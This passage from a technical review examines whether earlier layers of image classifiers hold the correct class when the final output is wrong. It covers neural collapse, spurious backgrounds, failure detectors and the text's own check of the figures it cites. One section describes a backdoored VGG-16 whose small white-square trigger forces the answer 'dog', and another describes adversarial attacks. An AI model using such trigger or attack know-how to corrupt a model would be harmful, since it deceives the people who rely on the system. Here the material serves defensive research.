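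This readout can't have learned the task separately, because all its weights come from the network. However, it can be applied at only a few layers. In ResNet-50, only the last three of the sixteen blocks have outputs of the right shape, and VGG-16 has no residual blocks. The final classifier is also fitted to the typical values of the last representation, so a wrong answer at an earlier block may only mean that the values there are on a different scale.

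Dharmaretnam and Fyshe's word-vector test has no weights to fit, so it also avoids this problem, but it brings in knowledge from text. In the word vectors, "lion" is already closer to "tiger" and "hen" than to "toaster", and the test uses these relations to interpret the layer. The layer may contribute only a rough visual cue, such as curved outlines, which the word vectors then link to animals. Running the test on an untrained VGG-16 would show how much its success depends on what the network has learned. Random filters might also score above chance, since raw pixels did on the related 2 vs. 2 test.

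### Readable is not the same as used

Even a perfect control for what the probe learned would not show whether the network uses the evidence. In the untrained MNIST network, an extreme case, a probe can read the digit from the layers almost perfectly, but the random final classifier makes no sensible use of it. A trained network may also fail to use some of the evidence that a probe can read.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the representation and check whether the output changes. The output may change even if the network doesn't use that information, because the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the class. Suppose one number in a representation measures evidence for a hull and another measures evidence for water, and nearly all training photographs of boats show both. A probe for boats might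 learn a weight of 1 for each. A photograph of an empty seashore has the representation (0, 1). Removing the probe's direction turns it into (−0.5, 0.5), which halves the evidence for water. If the network's score for "seashore" depends on that number, the score will fall, although the photograph contains no boat. The network would then seem to use information about boats to recognize seashores.

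Applying the network's final classifier after an earlier residual block is less open to this objection, because it is equivalent to deleting all the later blocks. If this gives the correct class and the full network doesn't, the classifier could use the evidence at that point, and the later blocks together changed the answer.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also deleted blocks one at a time. In two of their four networks, deleting the first blocks destroyed accuracy, but deleting most of the later ones barely affected it. In the other two, no single deletion had such a drastic effect. These results are averages over all images. Repeating the experiment on misclassified images would show which deletions restore the correct class. Correctly classified images would serve as a control.

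## Why would later layers override the right class?

Deleting a network's later blocks can show that they changed a correct answer, but not why. With ordinary photographs, late layers may compress images towards class averages or respond to distracting details, or the final classifier may give misleading features too much weight. Attacks on networks are a useful comparison because we know what caused those errors.

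### Compression towards class averages

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost all its training images correctly. They used three network designs and seven datasets, including ImageNet, and found the same pattern developing in the last hidden representation. They called it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

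- Training images of the same class get almost identical representations, so each one approaches its class average.
- The class averages spread out evenly. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for 1,000.
- The final classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
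- The final classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest average.

In a fully collapsed network, the final classifier always chooses the class whose average is nearest in the last hidden representation, so comparing distances there would never recover a class that the output missed. The first invented example, in which the classifier chose B although the average for A was nearer, could not occur in such a network.

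Collapse also suggests how a correct class could get lost. An image may lie between two classes at an intermediate layer until later layers pull it to one side. This changes the answer only if the later layers divide the classes at a different point from the readout, because pulling an image towards the class average it is already closest to leaves the answer the same.

Suppose a layer describes each image with one number, low for class A and high for class B, and a probe divides the classes at 0.5. Each of the next three layers triples the number's distance from 0.45 and clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

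| Image | Intermediate layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Three layers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second image starts on A's side of the probe's boundary and ends clearly on B's side. This is destructive overthinking if the image's label is A, but a correction of the probe's mistake if the label is B. Compression turned an existing small difference between the probe's boundary and the later layers' boundary into a clear answer. This fits the low confidence of the internal classifiers when they were right and the final classifier was wrong.

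### Test images don't fully collapse

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse of each class on training images, where the network makes almost no errors. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether test images collapse too, and defined a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the network maps every test image to the average of its most probable class. They consider this impossible in practice, since it would have to hold even for a network trained on ten images. In the weak version, the network maps every test image to some class average, which may be the wrong one.

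We would see the weak version of collapse if compression pulled every borderline image all the way to one side. Hui and colleagues found that training images collapsed in many settings, but test images did not collapse even in the weak sense. So compression doesn't usually move a misclassified image all the way to the wrong class's average. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is a matter of degree and starts before the network fits all its training images, so compression may still move the image part of the way.

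Much of the evidence on lost classes comes from VGG-16, and VGG networks don't fit the theory especially well. Hui and colleagues found that in VGG networks on CIFAR-10, even the training images still varied noticeably within each class.

They also show that complete collapse need not cause any errors. We can add layers to a trained network that turn its decision into a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class. All the test images then collapse in the weak sense, but every prediction stays the same.

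The evidence on test accuracy is mixed. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy and resistance to attack improved as collapse progressed, which suggests that compression does no harm on balance. Hui and colleagues found several settings in which more collapse on the training images coincided with worse test performance. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves, for a simplified network, that collapse can occur alongside a vanishing test error if a linear rule can separate the classes and there are enough training images. None of these results tracks individual images, so a network could improve on average while compression pushed some images toward the wrong class.

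Hui and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that earlier layers partly collapse, which could affect the probes too. If the training images of each class form a tight cluster, many boundaries separate the classes perfectly, and the training images do little to determine which one a probe learns. Test images are more spread out, so some will fall between two of these boundaries. A probe and the final classifier could then disagree about those images even if no later layer removed evidence.

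*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) proposes that the layers of a sufficiently large network split into two groups. The earlier layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, called the tunnel, compress the extractor's output and make the network worse at handling images unlike its training data. The split is present from early in training.

If this hypothesis is right, a probe at the end of the extractor should do about as well as the final classifier. Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16 fits that prediction, because its sixth internal classifier was slightly more accurate than the final one. Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 fits less well, because the probe error still fell clearly at the last block. The hypothesis also predicts harm on unfamiliar kinds of images, whereas the errors in these studies come from test sets that resemble the training data. To connect the hypothesis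 to these errors, researchers would need to count how many test images gain and lose the right class inside the tunnel.

### What each layer discards

Late layers could also override a class by discarding the evidence for it. The reconstructions by Spiridonov and colleagues show how much of its input's variance each layer preserves. In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, this share fell from almost 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position.

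Most of what is lost may be irrelevant to the class. A layer can drop differences in lighting or position without harming the prediction, and it can lose the decisive evidence for a class while preserving nearly all the variance. In a residual network, information lost inside a block may still reach later layers, because the residual connection carries the block's input past it. Spiridonov and colleagues also did not examine misclassified images.

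The losses also seem to depend more on the architecture than on what the network learned. The best predictor of the losses was the number of directions in which the input varied, relative to the number of output channels. In VGG-16, trained filters on average preserved only about 3 percentage points less of the variance than random filters.

In a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer preserved 98% of its input's variance, compared with 75% in a version trained on CIFAR-100. Yet Kaya and colleagues' internal classifiers recovered the largest share of errors on CIFAR-10. Large losses of variance in the last convolutional layer therefore can't be the general explanation, although a small loss of information needed to identify the class might still matter.

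### Distracting detail

In Tiny ImageNet, 46 images were classified correctly only by VGG-16's first internal classifier. Kaya and colleagues attribute the later errors to irrelevant finer details that later layers pick up. Heat maps for a few of the images are consistent with this explanation. For example, a banana's exposed top apparently led the final classifier to label the image "ice cream".

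However, luck could explain many of these 46 images. Every other classifier was wrong on the same 2,550 or so of the 10,000 test images. The first internal classifier was right on 46 of these, or 1.8%, compared with about 32% of the remaining images. Guessing blindly among the 200 classes would have got about 13 right. A classifier that could narrow each image down to 55 classes, including the right one, and then guessed among them would have got about 46. We would expect this modest ability from a classifier that responds to rough shapes and colours.

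The hypothesis could also apply to some of the roughly 300 images that the first internal classifier got right and the final classifier got wrong, even if another internal classifier was also right. But the final classifier corrected about 3,800 of the first one's errors. If finer detail accounts for both kinds of change, it fixed about twelve times as many errors as it caused.

We could test this explanation by covering the suspected detail and checking whether the final classifier switches to the correct class. As a control, we could cover an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph. Without such a test, the explanation is a reasonable guess about a few images.

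### Misleading features in the final classifier

The final classifier alone may also be at fault. Its weights reflect whatever predicted the labels in training, including backgrounds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One dataset they used, Waterbirds, consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background.

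They trained a network in the usual way, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a smaller set in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the network handles worst, rose from about 75% to 93%. They also tested a network that had to recognize blond hair in a dataset of faces, where few training images showed blond men. Its worst-group accuracy rose from about 47% to 88%.

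An invented example shows how this can work without changing the hidden representation. Suppose one number measures how much the bird looks like a water bird and another measures how much the background looks like water. The network outputs "water bird" if the weighted sum is positive. Both weights are originally 1, and after retraining the background's weight is 0.2.

| Photograph | Bird | Background | Original score | Retrained score |
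|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on land | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.6 (right) |
| Water bird on water | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 (right) | 1.0 (right) |
| Half-hidden water bird on water | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 (right) | −0.1 (wrong) |

The last row shows the drawback of retraining. When the bird is hard to see, the background is a useful clue, and the retrained classifier uses it less. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks also lost about 4 points of average accuracy on both datasets, with the combinations weighted by their share of the training data.

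Changing only the last layer's weights was enough to correct many predictions, so the frozen representation still contained usable evidence about the bird. The new last layer is a trained probe, and it learned from balanced labels that the original classifier never had. This difference in training is a good reason not to claim that the original network had already recognized the bird, but it doesn't count against the explanation.

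Later work qualifies both the objection and the claim in the title. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that retraining can help greatly even when the new data include few of the rare combinations, so the data need not be perfectly balanced. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that networks with a retrained last layer remain susceptible to misleading features, even where worst-group accuracy improves.

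Of the three explanations, this one has the best experimental support, because changing only the suspected part corrects the errors. It also fits the result in Dharmaretnam's thesis that VGG-16's fully connected layers still favoured the correct class. However, the experiments used datasets with a strong, known false clue. Ordinary ImageNet errors have many possible causes, and nobody can balance the training data for a clue they haven't identified. The explanation also places the fault in the final classifier, so it can't explain cases where the evidence disappears several layers earlier.

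### Images altered to cause an error

Adversarial images make it easier to see where the answer changes, because the original photograph shows what the network would otherwise have predicted. Dharmaretnam and colleagues made six altered versions of each of 100 photographs, each aimed at a different wrong class. These classes ranged from very similar to very different in meaning. Inception-v3 gave the intended wrong answer for 596 of the 600 altered images.

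In the 1 vs. 2 test on these images, early layers on average favoured the true class and late layers favoured the attacker's class. When the two classes were very different in meaning, the true class stayed ahead until quite late in the network.

This pattern follows largely from how such attacks work. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels, chosen for their effect on the output, so the first layers compute almost the same numbers as for the original photograph. Dharmaretnam and colleagues suggest that the changes probably accumulate from layer to layer. If each layer made the difference 50% larger, it would be about 58 times as large after ten layers.

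Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, tried to use the surviving evidence to correct attacked images. They argue mathematically that attacks affect intermediate layers less than the last one. But their argument shows only that an intermediate readout may still be right about an attacked image, not that it usually will be. Their correction system has three parts:

1. Small classifiers read the intermediate layers, and the system combines each of their answers with the network's own.
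2. Another component uses these readings to reconstruct the image in a form that the network may classify correctly.
3. A final component picks a few of the resulting predictions at random, favouring those it expects to be right, and averages them.

On CIFAR-10, the correction system raised average accuracy under five attacks from 3% to 63%, but only to 41% when the attacker knew about the system. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94% to 92%. The averages leave out two other attacks that Yang and colleagues tested. Under one of these, accuracy reached only 11%, and less than 1% if the attacker knew about the system.

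These figures also include the effect of the reconstruction step, so the intermediate layers are only partly responsible for them. Yang and colleagues report that when the attacker knew about the intermediate readouts, the readouts alone helped only on MNIST, the easiest dataset. An attacker who targets the intermediate layers can therefore cause errors in their readouts too. The readouts seem reliable in other experiments partly because the attacker was targeting the output.

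Al-Afandi and Horváth's *Class Retrieval of Adversarial Attacks* recovers the original class without reading any intermediate layer. The method changes an attacked image slightly towards each class except the predicted one, then chooses the class that was easiest to move the image towards, as measured by the network's loss. This works if the attack has moved the image only just across the boundary of its original class.

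The journal version, *Class Retrieval of Detected Adversarial Attacks* (Al-afandi and Horváth, 2021), reports recovery rates of 72% on MNIST and 65% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The workshop version reports 88%, 53% and 62%, respectively. Guessing among the nine remaining classes would give 11% on each dataset, since the ImageNet tests used only ten classes at a time. The workshop experiments assume that a perfect detector has already identified the attacked images. Even so, the high rates mean that recovering the class of an attacked image is weak evidence about any particular layer, because the complete network still responds to the original class even when its top answer is wrong.

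### A network with a hidden rule

In a backdoor attack, someone manipulates training so that the network works normally until an image contains a particular mark, or trigger. Kaya and colleagues attached internal classifiers to a VGG-16 that classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but almost always answered "dog" when a small white square appeared in a corner. The later classifiers did progressively worse on images with the square:

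| Classifier | Share of the computation | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 4 | 60% | 87% |
| Internal 5 | 75% | 76% |
| Internal 6 | 90% | 38% |
| Final | 100% | 12% |

The final accuracy of 12% is little more than the network would get by always answering "dog", since a tenth of the images show dogs. Kaya and colleagues then let the network stop at the first classifier that gave its answer a probability above 0.8. Accuracy on the triggered images rose to 84%, and the share of "dog" answers fell from 98% to 17%.

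This is the clearest known example of a network overriding a correct class that was easy to read from its earlier layers. The trigger causes the error, and the change happens over the last 40% of the computation. The early layers' output may still represent both the object and the square, with a linear classifier at that point using only the object. The later layers would then connect the square to "dog" because the attacker's training rewarded that connection.

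### From attacks to ordinary errors

Attacks prove that an override can happen, but they probably exaggerate how common and complete it is for ordinary errors. An attacker usually starts with a photograph that the network can classify correctly, so the evidence for the right class is strong before the attack. Ordinary errors include many photographs that are difficult for every network, like those that every network in Meding and colleagues' comparison got wrong. For these photographs, the intermediate layers may contain little evidence for later layers to override.

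The internal classifiers' confidence suggests the same difference. Stopping at a probability of 0.8 restored most of the backdoored network's correct answers, so its internal classifiers were probably very confident in many of their correct predictions. In ordinary destructive overthinking, the correct class had an average probability of only about 0.3. The datasets may explain some of this gap, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and is much easier than Tiny ImageNet.

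Misleading backgrounds are the closest natural equivalent of a trigger. Water behind a land bird can change the answer much as the white square does, although nobody has to plant the rule. Waterbirds would therefore be a good dataset for following an override through the layers. Researchers could paste the same bird onto land and water backgrounds, keep the pairs in which switching the background turns a right final answer into a wrong one, and attach probes to every stage. If the probes stayed correct up to the last hidden representation, the error would come from the final classifier. If they began to fail earlier, as in the backdoored VGG-16, the intermediate layers would already have made the bird's class harder to recover.

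## Can earlier layers flag or correct mistakes?

Stopping early restored most of the backdoored VGG-16's correct answers, but the same rule corrects few mistakes on ordinary photographs. Earlier layers might be more useful for flagging doubtful answers so that a person can check the images. Any such method has to work better than flagging the images on which the final classifier assigns its prediction a low probability, since that takes very little extra computation.

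### Stopping at a confident answer

Kaya and colleagues used a rule called confidence-based early exit. Each internal classifier in turn gives its prediction a probability. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the network returns that prediction and skips the remaining layers. If none of the seven classifiers' probabilities exceeds the threshold, the network returns the prediction with the highest probability.

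This rule can run on unlabelled images, unlike the oracle behind cumulative accuracy. In the frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4% at best. Cumulative accuracy is 75%, so the rule gained 1.8 of about 16 available points. The sixth internal classifier alone gets 59.3%, so some of that gain doesn't need a stopping rule.

The other frozen networks did no better on average. The middle column below shows the gaps Kaya and colleagues report for each dataset, and the last column shows the mean gain over their four networks, calculated from their results.

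| Dataset | Gap between cumulative and original accuracy | Mean gain from early exit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 points | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 points | 1.4 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14 points | 0.9 points |

These gains were measured at the threshold that gave each network its highest accuracy. Finding that threshold requires labelled images, and a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, even the best result was 0.2 points below the original accuracy.

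Kaya and colleagues also write that early exits increase accuracy by "up to 8%". This matches a rise from 58.6% to 63.4%, which is 4.8 points, or 8% of 58.6. But the 63.4% comes from a VGG-16 trained from scratch together with its internal classifiers. The sixth classifier in that network gets 63.1% by itself, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the new training.

Early exit is better at saving computation. The frozen VGG-16 kept an accuracy of 58.5% with at most three quarters of the usual operations.

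### Why confidence picks the wrong answer

When an intermediate layer predicts the correct class but the final classifier does not, the correct prediction has an average probability of about 0.3, whereas VGG-16's wrong final answers average 0.71. A rule that picks the prediction with the highest probability will therefore usually choose the wrong final answer over the correct earlier one.

Suppose an early classifier gives "banana" 0.30, the final classifier gives "ice cream" 0.71, and every other prediction scores below 0.71. At a threshold of 0.8, no classifier is confident enough to stop early, so the network returns "ice cream". A threshold of 0.25 would let the network return "banana", but it would also stop many other images at classifiers that are much less accurate than the final one. At a threshold of zero, every image stops at the first internal classifier, which is right only 24%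 of the time. When Kaya and colleagues lowered the threshold enough to halve the computation, the frozen VGG-16's accuracy fell to 44.2%.

A better threshold can't solve this. If an intermediate classifier's probabilities are accurate, its predictions with a probability of 0.3 are right 30% of the time. Accepting them helps only on images where the final classifier is right less than 30% of the time, and identifying those images is most of the problem.

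### Measuring disagreement

Kaya and colleagues saw the disagreement between classifiers as a warning sign in itself and turned it into a confusion score. For each internal classifier, they take the list of probabilities it gives to all the classes, subtract the final classifier's list, and add up the absolute differences. The score is the sum over the six internal classifiers:

confusion(x) = Σᵢ Σ_c |p_final(c) − pᵢ(c)|.

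If the final classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an internal classifier gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the internal classifier adds 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0 to the score, out of a maximum of 2. The score also rises when classifiers agree on the class but differ in confidence. An internal classifier with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a final classifier with 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 both predict the first class, but the internal classifier still adds 0.9. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an earlier layer predicted a different class, let alone the correct one.

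Kaya and colleagues rescaled the scores using their mean and standard deviation on the training images. On the Tiny ImageNet test images, the rescaled scores averaged −0.29 for VGG-16's correct predictions and 0.71 for its wrong ones, a difference of one standard deviation. Softmax confidence, the probability the final classifier assigns to its prediction, averaged 0.93 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. They report that this difference is less than one standard deviation.

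Of 4,135 errors, 228 had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 980 had a higher softmax confidence. If we flagged every image that scored worse than the average correct prediction, we would miss 5.5% of the errors using the confusion score and 24% using softmax confidence.

### Counting the false alarms

That comparison is incomplete, because a score can miss very few errors by flagging almost every image. We also need to know how many of the 5,865 correctly classified images each score would flag, which Kaya and colleagues don't report.

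If half of the correctly classified images have a confusion score above their own average, the score flags 3,907 errors and about 2,930 correct images. Only 57% of the flagged images would be errors, and a person would have to check more than two thirds of the test set. If images were flagged at random, 41% would be errors.

For softmax confidence, the table assumes that 30% of correct predictions fall below their average, but the share of false alarms could well be smaller. No probability can exceed 1, so if correct predictions average 0.93, most are probably close to 1 and a minority of low values pulls the average down.

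| | Confusion score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 3,907 | 3,155 |
| Errors missed | 228 | 980 |
| Correct images flagged (assumed) | 2,930 | 1,760 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 57% | 64% |

Under these assumptions, the confusion score catches more errors but also raises many more false alarms. Its distribution may be lopsided, in which case fewer than half of the correct images would exceed the average. A fair test would set the two thresholds so that both scores flag the same number of correct images, then recount the missed errors.

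False alarms matter even more for an accurate network. Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16 gets 93.1% of CIFAR-10 images right, so it makes 690 errors in 10,000. If the confusion score flagged 94.5% of errors there too, along with half of the correct images, it would flag 652 errors and 4,655 correct images, so only about one flagged image in eight would be an error.

Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For flagging mistakes, this is the probability that a randomly chosen error is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

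### Learning to predict mistakes

We can train a second model to predict whether the first one is right, instead of using a fixed formula such as the confusion score. DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019), in *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, trained a second network on either the final output or the output of one intermediate layer. Over a wide range of tasks and networks, the second network's accuracy was between 65% and 85%. They conclude that intermediate layers contain information about whether the output will be correct.

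That conclusion is plausible, but the accuracy figures are hard to judge on their own. If a classifier is right on 85% of its images, a predictor that always answers "correct" is also right 85% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of errors and successes, it would be right only 50% of the time. The range also covers different tasks, so it doesn't show whether an intermediate layer adds anything to the final output. *Perceptron Theory Can Predict the Accuracy of Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier work that points the other way. That work predicted accuracy from the activations of different layers, and the last hidden layer and the output were the most useful.

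Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, compared predicting a network's mistakes from its intermediate layers with predicting them from its output alone. They trained a residual network on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and froze it. On another 10,000 images, they trained a linear probe after each residual block, and a model that used the probabilities from all the probes to predict whether the network was right. A similar model used only the network's output. They then repeated the experiment with 30% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones, which lowered the network's accuracy on clean test images from 90.4% to 77.4%.

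| AUROC on clean test images | Trained on clean labels | Trained with 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Model using only the output | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Model using probes at every layer | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, access to every layer made no difference. A simpler predictor, a logistic regression on the same probes, scored 0.88, which was worse than softmax confidence. With noisy labels, a model trained on the output alone scored 0.06 higher than softmax confidence, and adding the probes raised the score by another 0.08.

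The second gain is the best evidence that intermediate layers can help to flag mistakes. The network may have partly memorized wrong labels, which distorted its output more than its earlier layers. But the probes had also learned from 10,000 images that the network had never seen, so they may have worked as a second opinion. A small separate network trained on those images would be the right control. The label noise was also extreme and random, whereas label errors in a dataset like ImageNet are fewer and tend to involve similar classes or images with several objects.

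### Neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) checks a network's prediction against the training images. At every layer, the method finds the training images whose hidden representations are most similar to the new image's, and it counts how many of these neighbours have a label that differs from the prediction. It then compares this count with the counts for labelled images held back from training.

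For example, with ten neighbours at each of five layers, 35 of the 50 might have labels that differ from the prediction. If only 4% of the held-back images had at least that much disagreement, the prediction's "credibility" would be 4%. The neighbours are actual photographs, so they can also help a person understand the prediction.

Papernot and McDaniel report that credibility was below 10% on images that they had rotated or otherwise transformed and on images from classes outside the training data, while the ordinary network's confidence was 20% to 50%. This is an advantage on unfamiliar inputs, but the network can also misclassify images that resemble its training data. For example, if it mistakes a catamaran for a trimaran, the image's nearest neighbours may be trimarans at every late layer, which would support the wrong answer.

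Papernot and McDaniel also argue that whenever a network misclassifies an input, some layer must have moved it out of the correct class, because it started there "by definition". An image does have the correct label from the start, but its pixel values usually don't place it in a region that a simple readout assigns to that class, since linear probes on raw ImageNet pixels almost always fail. A change in the neighbours' labels between layers can signal a mistake, but it also happens when a network classifies an image correctly.

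### A baseline that is hard to beat

Several research fields had proposed scores for detecting failures without comparing them. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the main ones on six datasets and on many altered or unfamiliar versions of them. None of the proposed scores beat softmax confidence across the range of realistic failures.

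Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve. It starts with the images that the score ranks as most reliable, measures the error rate on those, and averages that rate as more and more images are accepted. It depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking, so it rewards a method that prevents mistakes as well as one that finds them. The convolutional networks gave these average error rates on ordinary test images, where lower is better:

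| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | iWildCam (wildlife cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.56% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with dropout | 0.52% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| ConfidNet | 0.53% | 7.3% | 14.3% |

ConfidNet is an extra component trained to estimate the probability of the correct class. It was slightly better than plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 but much worse on iWildCam. There were exceptions where it did better, such as a set of medical images on which it cut the average error rate from 1.0% to 0.5%.

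In a vision transformer, a score based on distances between hidden representations was worse than softmax confidence at finding ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-100 (2.1% against 1.4%, where lower is better), but better when the test included images from classes the network had never learned. Papernot and McDaniel's method has the same strength.

The benchmark doesn't settle the question about earlier layers, because Jaeger and colleagues didn't test the confusion score, Chen and colleagues' probes or the neighbours at every layer. But it sets a standard that any such method should meet, and it shows how easily a careless comparison can weaken the baseline. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so very high ones may all round to 1 and can then no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 94.9% with 64-bit numbers but 85.9% with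 the usual 32-bit ones. For the convolutional network, it was 93.7% with both.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Softmax confidence is still the usual standard for flagging mistakes. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark to support the view that softmax confidence is still the best score across many datasets and architectures.

A recent detector that uses intermediate layers appears to beat softmax confidence. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) applies signal-processing methods to activations from five points in a ResNet-50. A small network then predicts whether the ResNet's answer is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the detector's mean AUROC was 79.0%, against 50.5% for softmax confidence.

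There are good reasons to doubt this comparison. The baseline's AUROC of 50.5% is no better than guessing, but the ResNet-50 was right on 94% of the images, and Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.7% for softmax confidence in a convolutional network of the same accuracy on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues got 91%. Something about the evaluation was therefore probably unusual or wrong. The 79.0% is also the mean of three training runs that scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, and only the last of these would beat a baseline of 93.7%.

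The proposed explanation is also weak. Arunan J suggests that mistakes cause larger changes in the activations' frequencies from layer to layer, but the average change was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. If the changes are roughly normally distributed in each group, this difference gives an AUROC of only about 54%. The detector in the 90.9% run also did better without the component that measures frequencies, reaching 95.8%, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

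Detectors are also harder to train for accurate networks, which make few mistakes to learn from. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) used maps built from a ResNet-18's past mistakes to detect new ones. Detection accuracy reached 80% for trucks and 75% for dogs, but the shortage of misclassified images made the maps less precise and lowered the overall result.

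The most careful recent comparison comes from Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, who add information from the last hidden representation to softmax confidence. Their method, CANARY, works in four steps:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the training images' representations vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and softmax confidence already reflects them.
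2. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts the distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. A low percentile means that the image looks unusual for a correct prediction.
4. It combines the two as w ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) ln(distance percentile), with the weight w chosen on validation images.

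For the network in which confidence was least reliable, w = 0.7. An image at the 50th percentile for confidence but the 2nd for distance scores 0.7 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × (−3.91) = −1.66. Another at the 20th percentile for confidence and the 60th for distance scores −1.28. CANARY would flag the first image before the second because its representation is more unusual, although the network was more confident about it.

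Shin and Kim tested this on 77 sets of altered or unusual images, such as blurred photographs and drawings. For the two convolutional networks in their main table, the mean AUROC was:

| Score | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore (distances between representations, without softmax) | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.858 | 0.841 |

For EfficientNet-B4, CANARY therefore ranks about nine more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. The gain is small but consistent. In tests on five networks, CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of softmax confidence in 379 of 385 combinations of network and test set, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

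Shin and Kim's analysis also explains why hidden representations add so little. Measuring distance to images of the predicted class, instead of to all training images, improved the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence. The output already contained most of the class information in the distances. However, on CIFAR-100, another method based on the last hidden representation beat softmax confidence without being combined with it (0.801 against 0.792 for a ResNet-18). Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't catch a confident mistake on an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

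CANARY uses only the last hidden representation, so earlier layers could still add something. A brief search found no detector from 2025 or 2026 that uses earlier layers and beats a sound softmax baseline on ordinary classification errors, though a longer search might. Work on other vision tasks gives some reason to keep looking. For example, *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates an object detector's errors by combining internal features with the detector's outputs, because neither is enough alone.

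*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) uses a test that would suit image classifiers. VGGT is a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The paper sorts pairs of photographs into four groups by the network's confidence and measures how well failures can be predicted within each group. Within a group, confidence predicts failures barely better than chance, while a probe on internal features still distinguishes failures from successes. To apply this test to a classifier, researchers could take only the images whose predicted class has a probability between, say, 0.7 and 0.8, and check whether probes on earlier layers can tell the errors from the correct answers.

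## Do transformers and language models show the same gap?

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, are easier to examine in one respect. All their layers produce hidden representations of the same length, so the network's own final classifier can be applied to every layer without a probe.

A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each block adds an adjustment to every list, based partly on the list itself and partly on a weighted mix of the other tokens' lists. The mixing step is called attention.

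### Reading a vision transformer with its own classifier

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches, with one token per patch. Most versions add a class token, which starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches. The final classifier reads only the class token. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the classifier's weights to every token after every block. They scored each token by the rank it gave the correct class:

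identifiability = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / (number of classes).

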